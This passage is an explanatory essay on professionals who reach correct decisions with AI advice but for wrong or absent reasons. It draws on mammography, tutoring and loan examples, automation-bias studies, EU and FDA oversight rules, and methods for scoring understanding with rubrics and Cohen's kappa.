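# Right answers for the wrong reasons among experts who rely on AI

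## How a correct decision can rest on a wrong reason

Doctors, lawyers, analysts and engineers now make many decisions with AI systems that recommend an answer. A person who follows a correct recommendation decides correctly but may not know why the decision is correct. Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the correct answer, whatever the reasons behind them. Understanding means grasping why an answer is correct, and a person shows it by explaining the answer, applying it to changed cases and noticing when it fails. Accuracy is much easier to measure because it requires only a list of decisions and a list of correct answers.

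In a hypothetical case, a radiologist reads a screening mammogram with software that marks a faint shadow in the upper part of the left breast as suspicious. The radiologist agrees and recalls the patient for further tests. The shadow turns out to be overlapping normal tissue, but the patient does have a cancerous tumour much lower in the same breast. The screening programme records a cancer correctly recalled, even though the radiologist's report describes the harmless shadow as suspicious and doesn't mention the tumour.

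Software has done something close to this in testing. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) reports how a commercial AI program performed on 600 cases from the scheme that tests mammogram readers in Britain's National Health Service. One breast contained an 8-millimetre invasive tumour. The program placed five marks on the images, none of them on the tumour. The highest-scoring mark received 47, well over the recall threshold of 10, so the program recalled the right breast. The paper acknowledges that the marked spot could have been a further cancer that nobody biopsied, so it is not quite certain that the program's reason was wrong. The program's manufacturer paid for the research but, according to the article, had no part in producing it.

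How often AI software picks the right breast but marks the wrong place depends heavily on how visible the cancer is. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, two AI models each misplaced the mark in only one of 120 cancers detected by screening. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, a review from Norway's screening programme, found misplaced marks in 27 of 120 cancers that surfaced between screening rounds and had received the AI's top risk score. For cancers that do not show on the mammogram, UCLA Health's *AI could help improve early detection of interval breast cancers* reports that a commercial program flagged 69% of the images but marked the actual cancer only 22% of the time.

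In routine practice, an AI program can be right that a mammogram is suspicious but mark the wrong place. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, studied 24,427 screening mammograms at Johns Hopkins, of which 205 were from patients with cancer. The program rated 188 of those 205 as intermediate or elevated risk, but it marked the cancer itself in only 175. In the other 13, the warning was justified but the mark was misplaced. Seven of these 13 were among the 18 cancers that the radiologists had missed. The mismatch was therefore uncommon overall but concentrated in cases where a radiologist is least likely to notice it. These are the software's errors, however, and a good radiologist can dismiss a misplaced mark and find the tumour unaided.

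### Four combinations of answer and reason

A reason is sound if it is true of the case and supports the answer by the profession's standards. A right or wrong answer can rest on either a sound or an unsound reason, as these invented examples show.

| | Sound reason | Unsound reason |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Recalls a patient with cancer because of the tumour | Recalls a patient with cancer because of a harmless shadow elsewhere |
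| Wrong answer | Recalls a healthy patient because of a benign mass with the features of a malignant one | Recalls a healthy patient because of a skin fold that a careful look would have identified |

A tally of errors counts a radiologist's decision as wrong if she sensibly recalls a patient whose mass turns out to be benign, and as right if she recalls a patient with cancer because of an irrelevant shadow. Over many cases, sound reasons should produce more right answers than unsound ones, so accuracy is usually a rough proxy for competence. AI advice weakens that link because it gives right answers to people who have no sound reasons of their own.

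When researchers score the reading of the evidence separately from the decision, they find cases where one is right and the other is wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents, doctors still in specialist training, saw some wrong AI risk estimates. They gave each case a BI-RADS category, the standard grade of suspicion for breast images, and chose the next step in the patient's care. In 19.4% of the cases they had graded correctly, they changed the plan to follow the wrong estimate. A wrong grade with the right plan was rarer, at 4.3% of evaluations. The grade records the resident's own reading of the image, and the plan should follow from it, though a grade is not quite a reason.

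*Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar grid to classify earlier studies by whether the AI's advice was correct and whether its explanation was correct. Both criteria describe the AI's output rather than the person's reason, which can be sound despite a bad explanation or unsound despite a good one. The paper lists ten studies of correct advice with correct explanations, but only two of correct advice with incorrect explanations, the situation closest to the invented case.

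### Four people who give the same right answer

People who reach the right answer can still be in very different positions. Suppose four radiologists read the invented mammogram, with its misplaced mark, and all four recall the patient.

- One understands the case. She sees the tumour low in the breast, recalls the patient because of it, and notes that the marked shadow looks like normal tissue.
- One openly defers. He writes that he sees nothing convincing himself, but that the software gave a high score and has a good record on cases like this one.
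- One has no reason. The software suggested a recall and he clicked "recall". Asked why, he could not say.
- One believes a false reason. She describes the shadow as a suspicious mass and is confident that this is what the patient needs tests for.

Deference means accepting an answer because its source is reliable, without claiming to know the reasons for it. It fits awkwardly into the grid because "the software is usually right" is a good reason to accept the answer but doesn't explain why this patient needs a recall. Deference is also honest. A colleague who reads the deferring radiologist's note knows that nobody has vouched for a location and will examine the whole breast, whereas a confident description of a mass may lead the colleague to start, and possibly stop, at the shadow.

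There is little evidence on how real professionals divide among these positions. The nearest comes from *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), in which ten radiology residents graded 223 breasts alone and then reassessed them with AI output four weeks later. The residents had to pick a reason for each change from a short menu. They changed the grade 216 times. In 36.6% of these changes they reported that the AI had highlighted a finding they had overlooked, in 32.4% that they trusted the AI over their first judgment, and in 31.0% that the reason was something else or unclear. They changed only their confidence 325 times, and gave trust in the AI as the reason in 83.4% of those cases.

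The first of those answers mixes people who understood with people who believed something false, so the answers do not correspond exactly to understanding, deference and having no reason. A resident who mistook a harmless shadow for a real finding would sincerely report an overlooked finding. Self-report cannot separate the two groups, because a person with a false reason does not know that it is false.

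### Why accuracy does not separate them

If an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, everyone who always follows it is also right in 90. This includes people who defer to it, people who have no reason for their answer, people who talk themselves into a false reason each time, and people who understand every case but must accept the AI's answer under a workplace rule.

A person who understands, and is free to disagree with the AI, may still score no higher than the others. Suppose she rejects 6 of the AI's 10 wrong answers but also, being fallible, 6 of its 90 right ones. If the only choices are to recall or not, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one. She therefore gains six cases, loses six, and scores 90 like everyone else.

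The general version needs two terms. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong AI advice that a person rejects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct AI advice that a person rejects. If the AI's own accuracy is *a*, then for a two-way choice the person's accuracy is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Someone who always follows the AI has *c* = *f* = 0 and scores exactly *a*. Someone who checks its answers scores higher only if the catch rate *c* is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the false override rate *f*. That threshold is 9 times for an AI that is right 90% of the time and 49 times for one that is right 98% of the time. So as the AI improves, a professional who thinks independently finds it harder to score higher than one who does not, and can easily score lower.

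The scores diverge again when the AI becomes less accurate. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the AI is right in only 60 of 100 cases on its images. Everyone who still follows the AI scores 60. The radiologist who checks its answers scores 80 if her catch rate and false override rate stay the same, because she keeps 56 of the 60 right answers and corrects 24 of the 40 wrong ones. The hospital could not have predicted this 20-point gap from the earlier results.

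### Advice, explanation, overreliance and automation bias

AI advice is the answer or recommendation a system gives, as when a contract-review program tells a lawyer that a clause is unenforceable. An explanation is the reasons, highlighted evidence or text the system offers for its advice. A loan analyst might see the advice "refuse" with two reasons, high existing debt and a short credit history. Either the advice or the explanation can be wrong while the other is right. For example, refusing the loan may be correct because the applicant's income figures are false, even though the applicant paid off the listed debts long ago.

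Experts deferred to other sources long before AI, often with good reason. A structural engineer takes a bolt's strength from the manufacturer's table without testing the steel. The engineer defers to an AI system when they note in the project file that the system produced a load calculation and that they approved it based on the system's validation record.

Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology trade press article, gives an example. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the median share of cancers radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%. The radiologists also spent less time looking at the cancers.

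Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested BI-RADS grades that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. All the radiologists could see the images, but the inexperienced ones graded 19.8% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was correct.

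Overreliance is something a person does on a particular case, and automation bias is a disposition that makes it more likely. Neither term captures the case of the radiologist who recalled a patient because of a shadow. By definition she did not overrely, since the advice to recall was correct. She may well have had automation bias, but any harm it did on that case would not show up in a score.

### Why experts are a special case

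A lay person who takes good advice without understanding it usually loses little, because they couldn't have judged it anyway. An expert can check the advice against what they know, and there is some evidence that this helps them catch bad advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes how nine readers rated brain scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without the AI.

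The mammography experiment is less reassuring. Dratsch and colleagues found that very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. They did far better with wrong suggestions than their junior colleagues, but their accuracy still fell sharply. Both experiments are small, and their tasks differ. Rejecting a false report of an aneurysm may be easier than resisting a grade that is off by one category. Expertise therefore helps, but how much it helps can't be assumed in advance.

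Experts also differ in that other people act on their reasons. Taib and colleagues note that a reader marks a location partly so that colleagues who arbitrate or follow up the case can see the reader's "working out". They describe a second breast in which the program gave its highest score to a spot behind the nipple that hardly any human reader had marked, and scored the real cancer below the recall threshold. They warn that in practice the patient might have had an unnecessary biopsy. A surgeon who reads a radiologist's signed description of a mass at that spot has no easy way to discover that it began as a software mark. The signature carries weight because unassisted judgment is attributable to an identified, licensed clinician, whereas responsibility for algorithmic support is spread across developers, deployers and users, as Sánchez (2026) observes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review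 of AI and clinical reasoning.

Training may also make it easy for experts to describe whatever an AI points out. A radiologist can describe a shadow in correct professional terms whether or not it is a tumour, which a lay person could not do. None of these experiments tests this idea, but if it is right, false reasons will be harder to spot in experts than in novices.

### Clever Hans

Right answers on wrong grounds are usually named after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to solve arithmetic problems in the early 1900s. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) recounts that his owner was unconsciously giving him subtle cues to the answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that Hans could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face. Machine-learning researchers later borrowed the name for models that rely on an unintended cue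 in their training data, such as image classifiers that go by surface texture. Spitzer and colleagues then applied it to people who receive advice from AI, after an experiment in which some of 160 lay participants received correct advice with incorrect explanations.

The comparison with Hans best fits the radiologist who has no reason, because without the software he has nothing to go on, like Hans when he could not see his questioner's face. It fits the radiologist with a false reason less well, because she sincerely claims in writing to know how she reached her answer, and Hans never did. It does not apply to the radiologist who openly defers to the software, because that radiologist has told everyone where the answer came from.

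## Deciding whether a task needs understanding or only a reliable answer

Anyone who plans to test professionals for understanding should first ask whether their task requires it. A radiologist who recalls a patient because software recommended it, and records that reason, may be doing nothing wrong, since nobody can understand everything they rely on at work. But a judge who decided a lawsuit by copying a program's verdict would be failing at the job even if the verdict were correct.

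### Why a reliable answer may be enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century or more, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Defenders of opaque medical AI, meaning systems whose inner workings nobody can follow, argue that a doctor who accepts a well-tested program's answer is in much the same position as one who prescribes lithium.

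Their stronger examples are treatments that doctors thought they understood. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol, a form of vitamin A, to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group. A patient who asked for an explanation of either treatment would have heard a plausible one, but trial results would have been more useful.

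How far this argument applies depends on how much a profession knows about causes. A structural engineer can explain why an arch carries a load well enough to predict what will happen if the design changes. Much of medicine lacks explanations this good. Clinicians also adjust treatments for a patient's age or other illnesses in ways they can't fully explain, so requiring complete explanations from software sets a standard that many clinicians would fail. On this view, what matters is testing a system on the exact decision it will be used for, comparing it with current practice, and using it only for that decision.

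Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a more general account of when a doctor may believe what an opaque program reports. They call it computational reliabilism. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. The staff cannot follow the calculation, but they are justified in believing that a dose is right if the program is a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show this:

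- Developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They check that the results don't depend on some quirk of the model.
- The program, or others like it, has a history of successes and failures.
- Experts in the field judge the results.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations solve the problem. Suppose a second program draws a heat map showing which parts of a skin photograph led the first program to diagnose melanoma. The doctor needs some reason to believe that the map reflects what the first program did. If the second program is opaque too, the doctor is no better off than before. Durán and Jongsma accept that such tools can add to the evidence of reliability.

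They write that reliability is "necessary but not sufficient" for a doctor to act on an algorithm's result. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, because waiting is dangerous. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups accept the prediction and put safety first, so the prediction alone is not enough to decide what to do. The doctor must be able to discuss what each treatment would mean for the patient, but does not need to be able to explain how the algorithm ranked the treatments.

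This position is more modest than "reliability is enough", but it still has critics. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of the arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear. The fourth kind of evidence is one weak point, because experts can judge a program's results only if they know enough to tell good ones from bad, and they may lose that knowledge if they all defer to it. A hospital that counts expert approval as evidence of reliability therefore needs at least some experts who still think for themselves.

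### When experts override good advice

Independent judgment also has a cost, since an expert who rejects more good advice than bad can end up less accurate than the software.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this in tutoring. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. They counted praise as effective if it was specific and credited effort rather than talent. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had already decided the correct answers. Every participant completed a short training module, then judged 20 responses in each of five conditions: without AI, with the AI's advice alone, and with the advice plus written reasons, highlighted text or both. The researchers set the AI to be right 80% of the time.

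Averaged over all five conditions, the tutors judged 71.2% of the responses correctly and the lay people 74.7%. The results without AI and with the AI's advice alone show how the lay people came to score higher.

| | Trained tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI advice alone | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Catch rate | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| False override rate | 20.6% | 13.4% |

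The tutors caught more of the AI's mistakes than the lay people did, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. A person can beat an AI that is right 80% of the time only if the share of its mistakes they catch is more than four times the share of its correct answers they reject. The ratio was about 1.7 for the tutors and 1.8 for the lay people. Anyone who had accepted every piece of advice would have scored 80%, well above both groups.

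The tutors scored only slightly higher with the AI than without it. Without AI they were wrong on 25.1% of the responses that the AI would have got right, and with its advice they were still wrong on 20.6%, so they seem to have kept judging for themselves most of the time. Written reasons made participants more willing to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The reasons did not significantly improve accuracy, and the tutors' average time per response rose from about 6 seconds to about 10.

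This is limited evidence about expertise, because the tutors were 22 years old on average and, without AI, were no better at the task than lay people. Experts who do outperform lay people might be better at judging when to override the AI. Some of the tutors' "errors" may also have been reasonable disagreements, since even the two senior tutors did not always agree. And because nobody asked the participants for their reasons, the results can't show whether a tutor who rejected the AI's advice had a sound reason. The experiment does show that training and a willingness to disagree are not enough to improve on a fairly accurate AI.

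### Why being told an answer is different from understanding it

Alison Hills gives the best-known philosophical account of the difference in *Understanding Why* (2016), where she treats understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and reach the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case.

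Suppose a senior partner tells a junior lawyer that a clause barring a former employee from working for competitors is unenforceable. The partner is reliable, so the junior now knows this. If the partner adds that the clause covers too wide an area, the junior also knows the reason. But she may not know whether the clause would be enforceable if it covered one city instead of the whole country, or lasted six months instead of five years. On Hills's account, she knows why the clause is unenforceable but doesn't understand why.

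An AI system can give someone a true reason for its answer, but that person may only be able to repeat it. A correct answer with a correct reason is therefore poor evidence that the person giving it could handle the next case. Explanations can still help people learn, and a junior lawyer who hears twenty of them will probably start to see the pattern.

Hills developed her ideas largly with moral questions in mind, where relying on someone else's word seems more troubling than for ordinary facts. Many professional questions are about ordinary facts, such as the strength of a bolt. Her account explains what a person lacks when they have only the answer, but it leaves open whether a particular job requires that understanding.

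Historical research is one task that needs understanding. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026) describes a hypothetical report in which every citation is genuine and supports the sentence it is attached to. But the report's main claim about what caused the events only repeats another historian's view, without dealing with the evidence against that view or explaining why it applies to the question at hand. Checking the citations one by one would reveal nothing wrong. Jing's argument is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how often AI-written reports have this fault, but a legal brief or an investment analysis could easily have it too.

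The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warn in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. People easily mistake knowledge they can access for knowledge they have. Scientists may also think they are considering every plausible hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit their AI tools. If a whole field adopts the same tools, few people may be in a position to notice these mistakes.

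Messeri and Crockett draw on earlier research in psychology and the study of science. They did not measure the understanding of scientists who use AI, so their paper gives reason to look for the problem but doesn't estimate its size. If they are right, the radiologist who believes a false reason is a greater worry than the one who openly defers to the AI, because someone who knows they don't understand a case can ask for help.

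### Testing each position on the other's best example

A well-known pneumonia model is perhaps the best example for those who think experts need to understand. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which patients would die, and it ranked people with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals typically sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. But a hospital that used the scores to decide who could safely go home would have put those patients in danger. A doctor who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous would have seen that something was wrong, but checking the model's accuracy on past patients would not have revealed the problem.

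Defenders of reliability can correctly reply that the model accurately predicted who would die under the usual care, but nobody had shown that it could be used to decide who needed that care. A proper test of that decision would have exposed the problem. But someone first had to recognize that these were two different questions, which took knowledge of pneumonia and how hospitals treat it. The example therefore shows that somebody involved in testing the model needs to understand the disease, not that every doctor on the ward must understand every score.

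Lithium is a harder case for the other side, since a doctor who prescribes it cannot explain how it works. But she can explain why a particular patient should take it. He has bipolar disorder, trials show that lithium helps people with that condition, and his kidneys are healthy enough to tolerate it. She also knows what would change her mind, such as a decline in his kidney function. These reasons are sound by her profession's standards, and she passes Hills's tests for understanding why the prescription is right, even though nobody can tell her how lithium works.

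So the radiologist who clicked "recall" and could not say why is less like a doctor who prescribes lithium without knowing how it works than like one who prescribes it because software recommended it, without knowing the patient's diagnosis. Few people would defend that second prescription by pointing out that lithium's mechanism is uncertain. An expert usually needs to understand the case in front of them, and can often do so without understanding the software or the drug.

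Radical mastectomy is a harder case, because the surgeons who favoured it could explain their reasoning, apply it to new patients and teach it to trainees. They would have got full marks in an examination set by other surgeons of the time. They lacked understanding because their theory was false, which only trials could show. A profession can test its members' understanding only against what it currently believes, so it has good reason to keep recording outcomes as well. The example also fits Messeri and Crockett's warning rather well, because the surgeons believed they understood more than they did, long before AI.

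What to conclude from the tutoring experiment depends on how the judgments will be used. If a company wants to sort thousands of recorded sessions into good and bad praise, it should probably let the AI do it, or have people follow the AI's advice. If an experienced tutor has to help a new one improve, the verdict "not effective" is of little use without the reason.

### What the law assumes

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it.

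Most of Article 14's requirements concern the system rather than the individual case. A radiologist could know which kinds of cancer a program tends to miss without knowing why it flagged a particular patient. The requirement to interpret the output correctly comes closest to requiring an understanding of the case, but a person could meet it by knowing what a risk score of 47 means. Article 14 also sets no catch rate that overseers must reach.

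It does not yet apply to any system. The European Commission had originally expected the rules for high-risk systems to start in August 2026 or August 2027. The EU then postponed them through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, the first formal set of changes to the Act according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates appear in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

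- **2 December 2027** for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk. These include systems that help judges to research and interpret facts and law.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. This is the date for most software that reads mammograms.

A system already on the market or in use before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private clinic could therefore use an older program for years without Article 14 applying to it. The same amendment relaxed a separate duty on staff training. Companies that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate, and now have to take measures to support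 the development of that literacy.

American law comes closer to requiring reasons. Since 2016 it has exempted some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets the exemption in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (current version 29 January 2026).

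A program that reads mammograms cannot qualify for the exemption, which excludes software that analyses medical images. It remains a medical device whether or not the radiologist can review its reasoning. A program could qualify if it used the family history, earlier mammogram results and BRCA1 gene status in a patient's record to suggest that her doctor consider more frequent screening, and if the doctor could review the basis for that suggestion.

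The FDA recommends that developers tell the health professional what the software is for, which patient information it needs, how they built it and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data. Much of this helps the professional judge whether the software is reliable, but doesn't explain why its suggestion is right for this patient. The facts about the patient come closer to explaining that, especially if the software shows how it applied a guideline to them.

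Urgent decisions do not qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. According to the National Law Review, many health care settings could count as time-critical, so software for them is still more likely to be treated as a device.

The guidance has become more permissive in other respects. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), which discusses the 6 January version that the current guidance replaced, describes the changes as part of a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without prior review. A single recommendation gives a doctor less prompting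 to compare alternatives than a list does, though she can still compare them.

Both the European and the American rules focus on what a person is able to do, on the assumption that professionals who can check the AI's output generally will. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study could check every suggested grade, but wrong suggestions still lowered their accuracy. An employer who complies with either law therefore still doesn't know whether the staff understand their decisions.

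### Four questions to ask about a task

Deferring to an AI system makes sense only if there is good evidence that it is reliable for the decision at hand. Where that evidence exists, four further questions help decide whether users also need to understand the system's answers.

- Must the expert give reasons to someone who will act on them or challenge them?
- Must the expert handle unusual cases, unlike those on which the system was tested?
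- Must the expert notice when the system fails?
- Must the expert teach others to do the work?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, somebody needs to understand the answer the AI gives. The next question is whether that has to be the person making the decision or could be a colleague.

In routine cancer screening, biopsies and later diagnoses eventually show which patients had cancer, so there is evidence of how reliable the answers are. If the reader and the software both find nothing suspicious, nobody is likely to ask for an explanation. But if the reader recalls the patient, colleagues will act on the reader's description, so the reader needs either to understand the finding or to say plainly that it came from the software.

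A clinic can send unusual mammograms, such as those of patients who have had breast surgery, to a specialist if it can reliably identify them. Whoever monitors the programme's results is better placed to spot a gradual decline, for instance after a change of scanner, because a single reader sees too few cancers to notice it. But the results can take years to arrive, so some readers must also be able to recognise a bad mark when they see it. Some must also be able to teach trainees. A screening programme can therefore let readers defer to the AI on many clearly normal cases, as long as it keeps enough readers who understand the images and has them read the recalls and the difficult cases.

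In a court judgment, the reasons are part of what the court produces. The losing party is entitled to know why it lost, and an appeal court needs the reasons to decide whether the judge made an error. In common-law countries, later courts follow the reasoning as well as the result, so a correct verdict with a bad reason can do damage in future cases. The judge cannot leave the reasoning to a colleague, because the parties are entitled to the reasons of the person who decided the case.

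Contested court cases are often unusual in some respect, since the parties tend to settle when the answer is obvious. Errors are hard to detect from outcomes because no later test reveals the right verdict, as a biopsy can for a diagnosis. For the same reason, it is hard to show that an AI system decides cases reliably. A developer could show that its system agrees with past judges, but both could be wrong. Lawyers and lower courts also learn the law by reading judgments.

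A judge can still defer on parts of a case. She may accept a program's calculation of the interest owed on a debt, or a forensic scientist's analysis of a DNA sample, without being able to reproduce either. But she must explain in the judgment why she accepted the result, and work out for herself what it means for the dispute.

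## Writing questions that show understanding, and scoring the answers

An employer who decides that somebody must understand the AI's answers needs to find out whether anyone does. The employer can do this by setting tasks that people can do reliably only if they understand. Asking "Do you understand this decision?" won't work, because people who believe a false reason will also say yes.

Hills's account of understanding as a set of abilities suggests what those tasks should be. Someone who understands a decision should be able to state the reason for it, say which evidence would change it, decide a slightly altered case, and spot a flaw in someone else's reasoning.

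### A scoring key for one case

A bank could build a test from the earlier example of a loan it should refuse because of false income figures. The applicant claims to earn £4,000 a month, but his bank statements show only £2,500, too little to cover the repayments. A credit report lists large debts, but letters in the file confirm that he paid them off years ago. The bank's AI system recommends refusal because of the debts, so an analyst who accepts its explanation will make the right decision for a false reason.

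A scoring key is a written list of what an answer must contain to earn full, partial or no credit for understanding. For this application it might look like this:

| Question | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why should the bank refuse? | The statements show less income than he claims, and too little for the repayments | His income looks doubtful, with no mention of the statements | His debts are too high, or the software recommended refusal |
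| What evidence would change your answer? | Proof that the rest of his salary goes into another account | "Better proof of income", with no detail | Proof that he has paid off the debts |
| Suppose the statements matched the salary he claims. What would you decide? | Lend, because the income covers the repayments and the debts are gone | Lend, with no reason | Refuse because of the debts |
| A colleague's draft letter blames the refusal on debts. Is anything wrong with it? | The debts no longer exist, and the real problem is income | It should also mention income | Nothing is wrong |

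An analyst who repeats the AI's explanation makes the right decision, refusing the loan, but scores 0 out of 8. An analyst who read the file properly should score 7 or 8.

The third question reveals that income is important, so it must come after the first, and the analyst must not be able to go back and improve the first answer. It also helps to include a change that should not affect the decision, such as doubling the size of the old debts. Otherwise an analyst could do well by assuming that every altered case needs a new decision.

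Some analysts will write that they refused because the software recommended refusal and has a good record. This answer earns no points for understanding, but the rater should record it as deference, not as a false reason.

Medicine has a tested key of this kind. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians named their three leading diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests. Raters gave 0, 1 or 2 points for the findings and for each next step. The final diagnosis earned at most 2 points, so a physician could not score well just by naming the right disease. A physician who proposed a wrong diagnosis got no points for it but could still earn points for sound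 reasoning about it.

Goh and colleagues tested their cases on 13 other people and revised the key before the trial began. They also allowed for several correct answers, since experienced doctors can reasonably differ. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a later trial with 92 physicians, used keys that experts had written through a Delphi process, in which they comment separately over several rounds until they largely agree. A bank could use a simpler method, for example asking three senior analysts to write down the reason for refusal independently. If they give three different reasons, the case is a poor test for anyone else.

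### Measuring whether two raters agree

Two people should score every answer separately, without knowing which analysts used the AI. In a tutorial on agreement between raters, McHugh contrasts recording whether a sepsis patient survived, which is hard to get wrong, with judging the redness of the skin around a wound. Scoring an analyst's reasons is much more like judging redness, so the raters need training and a check on how well they agree.

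Suppose two raters score 50 analysts' answers to the first question about the loan.

| | Second rater gives 0 | Second rater gives 1 | Second rater gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater gives 0 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| First rater gives 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| First rater gives 2 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 15 | 50 |

They agree on 17 + 9 + 12 = 38 answers, or 76%. Some of that is luck. Each rater gave 0 to 40% of the answers, 1 to 30% and 2 to 30%. If they had handed out scores at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.34, or 34%. Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

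κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.64.

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Many medical researchers use the scale in *Inter- and intraobserver agreement of three classification systems for lateral clavicle fractures*, which labels anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". The raters in Goh and colleagues' trial reached 0.66. But these labels are conventions, and at a kappa of 0.64 the two raters still give different scores to 12 of the 50 answers.

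Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 0 and 1 the same as one between 0 and 2. Weighted kappa puts more emphasis on large disagreements, as *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals* explains, so it suits a three-point key. A common version counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. All 12 disagreements in the table are by one point, so the weighted kappa is higher, at about 0.83.

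When almost every answer gets the same score, kappa can be alarmingly low even though raters nearly always agree. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, raters agreed 97% of the time on one item, yet the version of kappa for more than two raters was only 0.027. The same thing could easily happen to a bank whose analysts nearly all believe in the debts. Suppose two raters each give 2 points to one of 50 answers and 0 to the rest, but they choose different answers. They agree on 48 of the 50, or 96%, which is just below what chance predicts, so kappa is slightly negative.

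The low figure is a reason for concern, because the two raters disagreed about every answer that either of them thought was good, but it depends on only two answers. The bank should report the percentage and kappa together, and test the key on a mixed group that includes some people who clearly understand the case.

Raters who still disagree can discuss the answer. Goh and colleagues defined disagreement in advance as a difference of more than 10% between two raters' totals for a case, and had those raters meet to settle it. Neither discussion nor a high kappa can show that the key is right, because raters can share the same mistake. Surgeons who believed in radical mastectomy would have agreed about which trainees understood breast cancer, even though the surgeons misunderstood the disease themselves.

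### Scoring the location as well as the answer

Radiology researchers often score part of the reason automatically by asking radiologists to mark where the disease is. Suppose a radiologist examines mammograms from 100 patients with cancer, recalls 85 of them, and marks the right spot in 77. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* calls the share of patients recalled case sensitivity (here 85%) and the share recalled with the right spot marked location sensitivity (here 77%). The radiologist correctly recalled the other eight of the 85 patients, or about 9%, because of something that was not the cancer.

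The choice of score can change which radiologist looks better. Suppose a second radiologist recalls 80 of the 100 patients and marks the right spot in 79. The first recalled five more patients but marked the right spot in two fewer.

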